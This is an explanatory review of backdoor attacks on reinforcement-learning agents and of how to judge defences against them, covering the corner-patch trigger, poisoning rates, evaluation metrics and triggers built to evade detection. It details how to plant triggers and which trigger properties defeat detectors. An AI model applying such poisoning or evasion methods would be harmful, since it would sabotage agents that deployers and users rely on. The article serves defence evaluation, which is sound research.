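# Fixed-pattern backdoor triggers in reinforcement learning, and how to judge defences built for them

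## Reinforcement learning agents and backdoors

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the agent and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a driving agent might go past a stop sign that carries a certain sticker. When the trigger is absent, the agent performs about as well as one without a backdoor.

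Research on backdoors in reinforcement learning has relied heavily on one trigger, a small fixed block of pixels in a corner of the screen. A defence that works against this block may not work against other triggers, and judging whether it does requires some terminology.

### The basic terms, in one Atari game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. In the version on the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, the player has five lives, earns points for each brick, and can take four *actions*: left, right, nothing, and "fire", which serves the ball, according to the Foundation's general guide to these games.

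The *state* is everything in the game's memory at a given moment. The agent gets only an *observation* of it, the 210 by 160 pixel colour picture on the screen. One picture does not show which way the ball is moving, so in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network the last four pictures at once, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Later work on Atari has often kept that format. Papers on backdoors tend to write *s* for both the state and the observation, as do the formulas below.

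The *reward* is the number that follows an action, here the change in score. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training, to keep games with very different scoring on one scale. The *return* adds up the rewards from now on and discounts the later ones:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the reward for breaking a brick twenty steps from now counts about 0.82 times as much as the reward for breaking one now.

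An agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action after a given observation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities, and a customer buys or downloads the network's weights. *Value functions* estimate the return an agent can expect. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) defines V(s) as the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice. "Left" has a large positive advantage when the ball is dropping towards the left edge, but all four actions have an advantage close to zero while the ball is still climbing towards the bricks.

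### From backdoored classifiers to backdoored agents

The idea began with image classifiers. Training a large network is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that such a network can pass every check on ordinary images and still fail on images with a secret mark. In their first experiment, the mark was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The backdoored network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, and it gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of marked digits. They then built a road-sign detector that misread more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

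Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, extended the attack to agents that play Atari games. *BACKDOORL* (2021) extended it to two-player contests, where the opponent's moves trigger the backdoor. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports backdoor attacks outside the simulator, with printable triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, offer a compact definition that covers all of these. Let x be an observation, f(x) the same observation with the trigger added, π_cl a clean policy and π_tar the behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoored policy π_bd then satisfies

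π_bd(· | x) ≈ π_cl(· | x)  and  π_bd(· | f(x)) ≈ π_tar(· | f(x)),

where the dot stands for the whole set of action probabilities. The definition puts no limit on what f may do. It could paint pixels, move an object, or (with x read as a stretch of play) arrange several steps in a row.

A backdoor is easy to confuse with an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in networks that nobody has tampered with, and Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues took trained policies for four Atari games and altered only their input. They used the network's gradients to find the direction in which a small change to each observation would do most harm. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on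 a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more, although the altered picture is identical to the original once a computer stores it in the usual 8-bit form. An attacker can also exploit such weaknesses without editing the input directly. The opponents in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reliably beat well-trained simulated robots by behaving in ways that disturbed the robots' networks, after training for less than 3% as long as the robots had.

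Unlike an attacker using adversarial examples, a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and then makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore concluded in 2017 that a defence that stopped adversarial examples would probably leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are meant to pick out a particular property of an input and treat it specially.

### Stamping a trigger on an observation

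For a block of pixels the operation f has a simple form, which Kiourti and colleagues used in 2019 and which Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, repeat with slightly different symbols:

s' = (1 − m) * s + m * D

Here s is the clean observation, s' is the stamped one, m is a mask of the same size, and D is the pattern. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0.

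A toy Breakout screen of 4 by 4 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, has a row of bricks (90), a ball (200) and a paddle (140). The attacker wants a white 2 by 2 block in the upper left corner, so D is 255 everywhere.

```
        s                     m                     s'
  0    0    0    0       1  1  0  0       255  255    0    0
 90   90   90   90       1  1  0  0       255  255   90   90
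  0    0  200    0       0  0  0  0         0    0  200    0
  0  140  140    0       0  0  0  0         0  140  140    0
```

For the first pixel of the second row, the formula gives (1 − 1) × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255. For the third pixel of that row, it gives (1 − 0) × 90 + 0 × 255 = 90, the old value. A mask value between 0 and 1 would blend the old value with the trigger's. At 0.2, the same brick pixel would become 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 255 = 123, and the trigger would appear as a faint overlay. Vyas and colleagues allow only mask values of 0 and 1.

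Neither m nor D depends on s, so the stamp is the same in every frame. The formula is therefore much narrower than Gu and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, which lets the trigger be any property of the input that a yes-or-no function can pick out. The stamp also erases what was beneath it, so in the toy example the agent can no longer see two of the four bricks.

### The attacker's two aims, and a control

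Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's goal in terms of expected total reward. R(π, E) is the reward that policy π collects in environment E, and E' is the same environment with the trigger in it. π* is an honestly trained policy, and π' is the backdoored one.

The attacker's first aim is to preserve *clean performance*, the return when no trigger is present. The difference |R(π*, E) − R(π', E)| should stay below a small threshold, or the customer will reject the agent. The second aim is to cause harm when the trigger is present, so the attacker makes R(π*, E) − R(π', E') as large as possible. When the attacker wants one particular action rather than general failure, researchers also report the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered steps on which the agent takes that action.

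They also require the honest agent to collect about the same reward with the trigger as without it, so |R(π*, E) − R(π*, E')| must also be small. This condition serves as a control. If an honest agent's reward collapses when a white block covers part of its screen, a suspect agent's collapse under the same block is no evidence of a backdoor.

A road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues shows why the control can matter in practice. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean images to 1.3% on images with a yellow square, but the honest network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 82.0%. About 8 points of the 85-point fall are therefore due to the square's effect on any network of this kind, and the rest are due to the backdoor. With a larger or worse-placed trigger, the part not due to the backdoor would presumably grow, and a defence could then look weak only because it fails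 to restore what the trigger had hidden.

### Who attacks, and what the defender has to work with

Kiourti and colleagues describe two attackers. One is a company that trains the agent for the customer. It can rewrite all the observations, actions and rewards that pass between agent and environment during training. The other supplies or tampers with the training environment while the customer runs the training. This attacker controls observations and rewards but cannot dictate the agent's actions, and has to be discreet because the customer can watch. Vyas and colleagues add a third, an insider who interferes with the environment and reward function in their employer's training run.

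The survey of attacks in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) includes two attacks from 2025. In the first, a supplier with limited access plants the backdoor through legitimate interactions alone. In the second, the attacker edits the weights of a finished network without any training data. Auditing the training run would not reveal the second attack, because it happens after training.

Being able to plant a backdoor is different from being able to trigger it. *PNAct* (2025) distinguishes changing the agent's input directly from changing the environment the agent observes. The stamping formula assumes the attacker can do the former, or something equivalent. On a physical robot, the attacker may be able to put a printed pattern in front of the camera but have no influence on the other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* addresses this problem.

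Defenders' access varies just as much, and a defence is usable only by someone with the access it requires. The defender in Vyas and colleagues has the trained network, including its weights, and an unmodified copy of the environment, but lacks the resources to retrain. The defender in Yu and colleagues receives only the finished policy. Their detector needs the policy's action probabilities but not its weights. It compares those probabilities with averages from clean play, so this defender also needs some trusted play. Defenders have the training data even less often. They have it when the customer ran the training, as with the tampered environment, but normally not when an outside company did.

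Defenders usually trust the clean environment too much. If the attacker supplied the environment, the defender's "clean" copy may also have come from the attacker.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over directly

Several defences for backdoored classifiers existed by 2019. Kiourti and colleagues examined three and concluded that, apart from one partial success, they did not extend to agents. Yu and colleagues list six defences that other researchers developed for agents between 2022 and 2024. New defences were needed because of the kind of output an agent produces.

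Unlike a picture of a stop sign, a moment in Breakout has no correct label. In 2017, Huang and colleagues needed a correct answer to push the network away from, so they used the action the policy ranked highest. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing agents, still describes that workaround. It is reasonable for a policy that plays well and has no backdoor, but a defender against backdoors cannot use it so freely, because the policy's choices are in doubt. The lack of labels also defeats a standard repair for classifiers, which is to delete the suspicious training examples and retrain on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues point out that the remaining observations have no correct actions to learn from, and that sending the agent back into the environment to collect new observations may bring in more poisoned data.

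Unlike an image classifier's errors, an agent's errors also accumulate, because each action affects what the agent sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this for an agent that learns by copying an expert. If the agent errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visits, and errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of errors over T steps is Tε. But an early error can lead the agent into situations the expert never visited, which its training didn't cover, and the expected number can then reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that no algorithm avoids this quadratic growth without further assumptions.

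These are worst-case results about imitation, not backdoors. Ross and colleagues also show that growth is only linear when the agent can correct a mistake within a few steps. In Breakout, the agent can correct a slightly misplaced paddle but cannot recover a lost ball. Still, the reasoning applies to both attacks and defences. An attacker may need the trigger for only a few steps at a bad moment. A defence that changes a small share of the agent's actions in clean play may reduce return by far more than that share suggests, so per-step accuracy, the natural score for a classifier, is a poor guide here.

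Finally, several actions may be equally good in the same situation. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. An unusual action on an empty road is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. An agent can also respond to its trigger every time without losing any return, if the attacker's action happens to be harmless at those points, so experiments have to report both attack success rate and loss of return. An agent without a backdoor may also choose "left" in situations that have little in common, so it is wrong to assume, as some classifier defences do, that each output has one typical pattern of network activity behind it.

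## The small corner patch used as the standard test

Kiourti and colleagues introduced the corner block, or patch trigger, in a 2019 preprint and presented a revised version at the Design Automation Conference in 2020. The two versions cover different numbers of games and report slightly different results, and later papers cite both.

### What the attack changes

The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel grey square in the top left corner of the picture, an area that Kiourti and colleagues call "supposedly irrelevant to the game play". On a triggered step, the square appears only in the latest of the frames the agent receives.

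The public training code behind these experiments comes from *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) and uses the common Atari format of 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The patch covers 9 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, or about 0.13%. If it appears in one frame of the usual stack of four, it makes up about 0.03% of the agent's input.

During training, the attacker stamps the patch on a small share of the observations and changes the rewards that follow them, so that they depend only on whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and not on how well it is playing. The learning algorithm makes actions with a high advantage more likely, and the altered rewards give the attacker's action a high advantage whenever the patch is present. The attacker does not change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm, so a customer who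 inspected either would find nothing wrong.

The attack has three variants. In the strong targeted attack, the outside training company can alter the agent's observations and rewards and dictate its actions. In the weak targeted attack, the environment supplier can alter the observations and rewards but not the actions. Both teach the agent to take a single target action, such as "left" in Breakout, when it sees the patch. In the untargeted attack, the agent learns to act almost at random then, because the attacker has no preferred action.

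### What the attack achieved

In the targeted attacks, Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the resulting agents took the target action on 99 to 100% of triggered steps. The untargeted attack needed 80,000 to 320,000 altered states, or 0.1 to 0.4%, depending on the game. The 0.025% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the targeted attacks. The 2019 preprint adds that patterns smaller than 3 by 3 need more poisoning.

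More tampering did not improve the attack. When the attacker altered a million states, a little over 1% of the total, the Breakout agent failed to learn the game, and a customer would have rejected it. In this kind of attack, an attacker who wants to preserve clean performance can therefore alter only a limited share of the training run.

Kiourti and colleagues measured the harm by picking a random moment in a game, showing the patch on every step from then on, and counting the steps until the agent lost a life. They call this count the *time to failure*. In the 2019 preprint, the backdoored Breakout agents lasted between 20 and 26 steps on average, depending on the variant, compared with 723 for an agent trained without the backdoor. The 2020 version gives 24, 27 and 32 steps, compared with 822. About 20 steps pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so a triggered agent misses the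 ball at roughly its first chance. At four frames per step, 24 steps are less than two seconds of play.

The attack has its most dramatic effect in Breakout. The averages below are from Kiourti and colleagues (2020) and cover all five games, with the points the agent gained before it failed in brackets.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
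| Qbert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, the attack's damage shows up much more clearly in the score than in the time to failure. The triggered agents gained no points, while the honest agent gained nearly 14,000. The triggered agents lasted about two thirds as long as the honest one, but the times varied so much between trials that this difference means little. Presumably an agent that has stopped climbing can hang on for a long time before anything knocks it off.

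### Why the patch is still the default

Defence papers published in 2026 still use this trigger. Yu and colleagues tested their defence, BehaviorGuard, on the 3 by 3 corner patch in four Atari games, and in their supplement they call patches of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 "commonly used". *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a 3 by 3 patch of random pixels in the top left or bottom right corner, and also tests sizes up to 6 by 6. *Plan2Cleanse* also uses small visual patches in its Atari experiments.

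Researchers tend to keep the patch even when they test something newer. Guo and Huang tried their detector on a 2025 attack that plants the backdoor in a different way, but the trigger was still a small square, 4 by 4. Yu and colleagues built a trigger that lasts several steps by moving a patch around the four corners of the screen. The patch is the default for a single agent that plays from pixels, but all three papers also test triggers made of another agent's actions, mostly in two-player contests.

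Researchers use the corner patch partly because it is easy to program and adds little to training time. Clemente and colleagues trained Atari agents for 115 million steps in 12 to 15 hours on one graphics card, which suggests that the 80 million steps used to train a backdoored agent would take roughly 8 to 10 hours. Stamping a square on 20,000 of those steps, or even on 320,000, adds almost nothing to that time, and the same few lines of code work in every game. To make a trigger out of game objects, a researcher would have to understand each game's graphics and rules.

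As a control, Kiourti and colleagues also tested the patch on an agent trained without the backdoor, and they report that it had no effect. Their code and the games are public, so other researchers can rebuild the attack. The code also lets users substitute their own triggers, so later tests are narrow more out of habit than because of limits in the tools.

Finally, a shared trigger lets researchers compare a new defence with older ones. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because researchers who can reproduce the attack may still be unable to reproduce the defences against it. SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, has the best triggered score in Breakout among the eight defences that Yu and colleagues compared. But *Plan2Cleanse* reports running SHINE's official code on Atari games and failing to reach the performance given in SHINE's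 paper, even after several emails with SHINE's first author.

Researchers also differ in how long they show the patch. Kiourti and colleagues stopped showing it when the agent lost a life. Guo and Huang gave the trigger a 20% chance of starting on each step and, once it started, kept it on until the game ended. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of harm from the same patch in the same game.

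The patch's convenience also depends on the attacker being able to edit the agent's observations directly. In 2021, *BACKDOORL* criticised earlier attacks for requiring this, arguing that it limited them to simple systems such as Atari.

### What a defence can exploit

A defence that succeeds against the patch may rely on any of the six properties below. An attacker could choose a trigger that lacks most of them.

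- The patch is always in the same place. Once a defender has found the location, the defence can cover it or train the agent to ignore it. Because nothing in that corner matters to play, covering it costs the agent nothing.

- The pixels always have the same values. A defender who wants to reconstruct the trigger has to recover only nine brightness values and their position, and can combine evidence from many observations to do so.

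- A single frame is enough to set it off. *Plan2Cleanse* treats the patch as a trigger of length 1, a special case of triggers that may extend over tens or hundreds of steps. A detector can therefore judge each observation separately, without any memory of earlier ones. An attacker who wants to cost the agent a life in Breakout must also keep the patch on screen for twenty steps or more, which gives the detector many chances.

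- It is foreign to the scene. The games do not draw such a square in that spot, so a stamped observation lies outside anything that clean play produces. A defender with a good sample of clean play can flag, or filter out, whatever does not fit.

- It does not depend on the state. The same square works whether the ball is rising or falling. A defender can paste a candidate pattern onto thousands of clean observations and check whether the agent's choice changes on nearly all of them, a test that would miss a trigger that works only in some situations.

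- It usually leads to one action. Under a targeted attack, the agent's action probabilities pile up on the target, which is easy to notice and gives a search something to aim for. Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, found a pattern close to the real patch in a targeted Breakout agent but failed on an untargeted one.

Some variations that papers report as robustness tests keep all six properties. Increasing the patch from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels raises its share of the frame from 0.13% to 0.51%, but it remains a fixed, foreign block that works in a single frame. Stable results across those sizes show that a defence is not tuned to one size, but they are no evidence that it would cope with a trigger that moves or looks like part of the game. The untargeted variant is a more demanding test because it removes a property, though only the last one on the list.

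### How to read the scores

The basic measure is the average return with and without the trigger. In Breakout, the agents that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 445.3 points without the patch and 33.1 with it. The standard deviation was 125 points without the patch and 82 with it. The deviation with the patch is larger than the average, which suggests that most triggered games end almost at once and a few last much longer. Yu and colleagues averaged over 1,000 games, which reduces the random error of the average without the patch to about 4 points. With only ten games, the error would be about 40 points, enough to make a good defence hard to tell from a mediocre one.

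Attack success rate is meaningful only when the attack has a target action. An untargeted attack has none, but it may still make the agent play badly.

The damage done by an untargeted attack seems to depend on the experiment. Kiourti and colleagues concluded that untargeted attacks were as effective as targeted ones, because the agents failed about as quickly or gained about as few points. When Yu and colleagues repeated the three variants, the Breakout score fell to 33.1 under the strong targeted attack and 28.7 under the weak one, but only to 212.5 under the untargeted attack. In all four of their games, agents under the untargeted attack kept between 43% and 49% of their clean score. The gap may come from how each team applied the trigger, or from measuring performance until one life is lost rather than over a whole game. Either way, a defence tested against the milder version has less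 damage to repair.

Raw scores are also hard to compare across games, since a perfect result in Pong is 21 and a good one in Seaquest is well over 1,000. Yu and colleagues therefore report a *mitigation rate*, which places the defended agent on a scale from the undefended triggered score (0) to the clean score (1):

```
                   defended return − triggered return without defence
mitigation rate = ----------------------------------------------------
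                     clean return − triggered return without defence
```

BIRD, a 2023 defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, gives a convenient example. With BIRD in place, the Breakout agent averaged 404.0 points under the trigger:

```
(404.0 − 33.1) / (445.3 − 33.1)  =  370.9 / 412.2  ≈  0.90
```

BIRD thus recovered about 90% of the performance lost to the trigger. Yu and colleagues, who developed a rival defence, measured this figure, so it is a useful but not neutral check on BIRD's own claims.

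The rate depends on how strong the attack is as well as how good the defence is. If the same defended score of 404.0 had come after the untargeted attack, which left the agent with 212.5 points, the rate would be 191.5 / 232.8, or about 0.82, even though the agent would be playing equally well. In Pong the scale runs only from 2.1 to 16.9, so a one-point difference changes the rate by 0.07.

A rate can also exceed 1. In Breakout, SHINE's triggered score of 570.9 gives 1.30, and BehaviorGuard's 517.8 gives 1.18. Yu and colleagues attribute rates above 1 to "regularization effects". That is plausible for a defence that retrains the agent, since extra training may make it a better player. It is harder to apply to BehaviorGuard, which leaves the network unchanged yet scored higher with the trigger than without it (517.8 against 465.2). Rates above 1 also make averages over games misleading. A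 defence with 1.3 in one game and 0.7 in another averages 1.0, which looks like full recovery although the agent in the second game still loses 30% of what the trigger took.

The mitigation rate also doesn't measure how a defence affects clean play. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a 2022 defence that filters every observation raised the triggered Breakout score to 220.7, a mitigation rate of 0.46, but it reduced the clean score from 445.3 to 212.2. The defended agent played about equally well with and without the patch, so the filter had apparently removed the trigger's effect but damaged the agent's ordinary play. A reader who saw only the rate might conclude that the defence had stopped about half of the attack, which would call for a different remedy. Readers can't distinguish the two cases unless the paper also reports the defended agent's clean score.

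Runtime detectors need another measure, because they raise alarms and may not change the agent's actions. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered step a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean step. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Guo and Huang score single steps, whereas Yu and colleagues' detector combines evidence from a whole stretch of play, which is an easier task, so the two papers' AUROC values are not directly comparable.

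A good AUROC also doesn't mean that most alarms will be correct. Guo and Huang drew their 10,000 test steps evenly from honest and backdoored agents, but in use almost every step is clean. A detector that catches 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise about 82 false alarms over the 822 steps that an honest Breakout agent typically survives. If an attacker then showed the patch for 24 steps, the detector would add about 19 correct alarms, and four out of five alarms would still be false.

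## Triggers that the corner patch does not represent

For almost every convenient property of the corner patch, researchers have built a backdoor that lacks it, but few backdoors lack them all. A trigger made of game objects may still look the same every time, and one that varies with the observation may still look out of place in the game. A defence that fails against one of these triggers may therefore work against another.

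| Trigger | Patch property it lacks | Patch properties it often keeps |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution: a rare arrangement of things the environment can show | Foreign to the scene | Same arrangement every time, visible in one frame |
| State-dependent: a pattern fitted to the current observation | Independent of the state | Foreign to the scene, visible in one frame |
| Sequential: a pattern spread over several steps | One frame is enough | One fixed rule |
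| Another agent's actions | Fixed pixels in a fixed place | Same action every time |
| Physical: a printed pattern or an object | Exactly the same pixels every time | Visible in one frame |

### Arrangements that the environment could produce itself

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger in-distribution if the environment can produce the observation that contains it, and "simple" if it can't. The grey corner patch is simple, because Breakout never draws it. Their example of an in-distribution trigger in Breakout is the ball at a particular position, moving at a particular speed and in a particular direction. A particular brick missing from the wall would also qualify.

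The idea was tested in Parameterized LavaWorld, a small grid in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger is a cross or T formed where this line meets the river, and it makes the backdoored agent walk into the lava. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and went to the trigger in 94 of 100 with it.

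A defence that flags foreign objects would find little to flag in this trigger, because every square of it is ordinary lava. The defender can cover the corner patch, but covering this trigger is risky because an agent that cannot see the lava may walk into it. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesise that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods usually look for anomalies, but they did not run a detector to test this.

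Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, followed with four environments:

- In *LavaWorld*, the trigger adds a constant to every number in the observation or multiplies every number by one. The agent then walks into lava.
- In *Randomized LavaWorld*, ten lava squares lie scattered over the grid. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares or an arrow of three, and the agent steps into one of them.
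- In *Colorful Memory*, the agent sees an object at the start and must pick the matching one at the end of a corridor. The trigger is a particular sequence of wall colours, and the agent picks the wrong object.
- In *Modified Safety Gymnasium*, a simulated three-wheeled car uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances, to reach a green circle and avoid a red one. Blocks wander around the scene. When two of them hold set positions around the car, it drives to the red circle.

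The LavaWorld trigger is out-of-distribution, but the 2021 environment with nearly the same name had an in-distribution trigger. A defence paper that reports success "in LavaWorld" may therefore have tested against either kind.

Finished agents had success rates of 93% in Randomized LavaWorld, 98% in LavaWorld and Modified Safety Gymnasium, and 100% in Colorful Memory. Except in Modified Safety Gymnasium, these rates include only agents that had already passed a performance threshold, so the share of all training runs that reached 95% success is more informative.

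| Environment | Trigger | Honest runs that learned the task | Backdoored runs that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Out-of-distribution | 92.2% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | In-distribution | 100.0% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | In-distribution | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | In-distribution | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The hardest and the easiest triggers to plant were both in-distribution, and the out-of-distribution trigger was in between. Difficulty seems to depend more on the task and the training set-up than on whether the trigger is out-of-distribution.

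The 93% for Randomized LavaWorld needs a further correction, since honest agents scored 23 to 25% on the same measure. This is possibly because the scoring gives credit to an agent that reaches the goal without having seen the cross. Only about 70 of the 93 points would then be due to the backdoor. In Colorful Memory and Modified Safety Gymnasium, honest agents scored 5% or less.

In Colorful Memory, the agents also often picked the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger, a problem the corner patch rarely causes. The researchers therefore added training environments where the colours nearly matched the trigger but the agent had to behave normally. This made the backdoor more precise. It may also make the trigger harder to reconstruct, since a search can no longer rely on partly correct guesses having a partial effect.

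Both papers had funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA also started TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors that includes a public detection challenge. Ashcraft and Karra planned to release their code through TrojAI's repository. Ashcraft and colleagues offer the four environments for "further test and evaluation", but they do not mention the challenge. Their success rates show that the triggers work, but they report no detection results, so the paper does not show whether detectors would miss the triggers.

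### Two meanings of "in-distribution"

In 2021, Ashcraft and Karra counted a trigger as in-distribution if the environment *could* display it. Ashcraft and colleagues describe in-distribution triggers as ones that "occur naturally" in the data from training, testing and deployment. But they chose their triggers because these almost never occur by chance, so the triggers fit the 2021 definition better than the one Ashcraft and colleagues give.

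Some triggers occur by chance far more often than others. In Colorful Memory, each wall square has one of six colours. The trigger at the end of the corridor covers nine squares, so a given pattern appears by chance in about one in 10 million (6⁹) episodes. The trigger in the starting room covers only three squares, so a given pattern appears in one in 216 episodes. A customer who tested the agent for 1,000 episodes would almost certainly never see the first pattern but would see the second about five times. For the lava cross, a simple estimate that treats every free square as equally likely is between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 11,000 layouts, depending on whether the 11 by 11 grid includes an outer wall.

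Another of Ashcraft and Karra's experiments, at the opposite extreme, uses Pursuit, in which several agents must surround a randomly moving target. They retrained one agent to stop short, with "one step from surrounding the target" as the trigger. This trigger occurs whenever the team is about to succeed, so the attacker does not have to do anything. But a customer would soon notice that the agent never finishes the job, which makes this closer to open sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

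If the trigger turns up regularly in clean play, ordinary testing can reveal the bad behaviour, but a filter built from that play will let the trigger through. If the trigger almost never turns up, ordinary testing will miss it. A detector could still flag it as unfamiliar, but only if it checks whole arrangements, because each square or pixel is normal on its own. A claim that a defence handles in-distribution triggers therefore means little without an estimate of how often the trigger occurs by chance.

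Whether a trigger is in-distribution also depends on the time span considered. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, two wandering blocks could easily end up on either side of the car for a moment, but they would almost never follow it for a whole episode. Ashcraft and colleagues concede that such a sequence is almost certainly out-of-distribution, but answer that it makes no difference to their agents, which receive only one observation at a time. That is true of the agents, but a defender's monitor can have a memory and could notice two blocks moving in step with the car.

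### Patterns fitted to the agent

The corner patch works in any state, which makes candidate patterns easy to test. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, a paper from the 2024 AAAI conference, tried to remove this property. They tuned the trigger's position and pixel values so that learning the backdoor changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game. They also showed the trigger only in states where the attacker's action does a lot of damage, which they measure as

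attack value(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, attacker's action),

where Q\* is the value function of the best policy. Like the advantage, the attack value is close to zero when the choice of action hardly matters.

This attack altered 0.002 to 0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of what Kiourti and colleagues needed for the corner patch. The agents took the attacker's action on 100% of triggered steps in all four Atari games. In Breakout, performance fell by 85% although the trigger appeared on only 0.47% of steps. A runtime detector therefore has far fewer chances to catch the trigger than it would with a patch that stays on screen for twenty steps or more.

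Cui and colleagues also ran the corner patch attack and got an attack success rate of 27% in Breakout and 16% in Space Invaders, compared with the 99 to 100% its inventors reported. This is probably because they used the same small amount of poisoning as in their own attack. Their comparison is good evidence that a tuned trigger needs less poisoning, but it doesn't show that the patch works badly with the amount it was designed for.

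It is less clear how much the trigger varies with the state. The abstract describes "distinct trigger patterns based on targeted state observations", but the published algorithm takes a single pattern as its input and adds it to every state it attacks. The proof that such an attack is possible also assumes that the clean environment never produces a state with the trigger, and it gives a white patch as an example. So a defence that looks for unfamiliar observations could in principle still work. Cui and colleagues report that one such defence, which projects observations onto the safe subspace (the directions in which clean observations vary), did not stop the trigger. They attribute this to how little the trigger changes the image, but the main paper gives no numbers.

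*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also optimises the trigger, but its trigger does not depend on the state. The agents observe a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. The trigger always overwrites the same number with the same value, which is within that number's permitted range. *TooBadRL* chooses the number using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and then searches for the value that pushes the agent hardest towards the attacker's action.

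With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the attack succeeded on 87 to 100% of triggered steps across nine control tasks. With A2C, an older algorithm, it succeeded on 54 to 74%. The paper's introduction gives higher "success rates" for some tasks, such as 99.94% for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. That figure combines attack success with clean performance; attack success alone was 94.8% in the main results.

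The choice of value made a large difference. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the combined score was 0.98 with the optimised value and 0.16 with a random one. Tests that use only arbitrary values may therefore subject a defence to an unusually weak attack. Checking whether each input is within its normal range would not help, because the trigger's value is a permitted one. Checking whether the value fits the other inputs might help, since a joint angle can be normal in itself but impossible given where the robot was a moment ago.

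### Triggers spread over time

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines a trigger as a set of constraints on a sequence of observations. The agent it attacks schedules jobs in cloud computing. A trigger of this kind could be a queue that grows for three steps and then shrinks for two. Each queue length would be normal, and only the order would activate the backdoor. In the paper's experiments, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean data was 97.8%. The attacker can also control how long the effect lasts.

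A detector that judges each observation separately cannot recognise such a trigger, even if it recognises patches well. Reconstructing the trigger is also harder. With 1,000 candidate patterns per frame, a defender has 1,000 tests to run for a single-frame trigger, but 1,000³, or a billion, for one that spans three frames in a particular order. A practical search would need some way to tell whether it is getting closer to the trigger.

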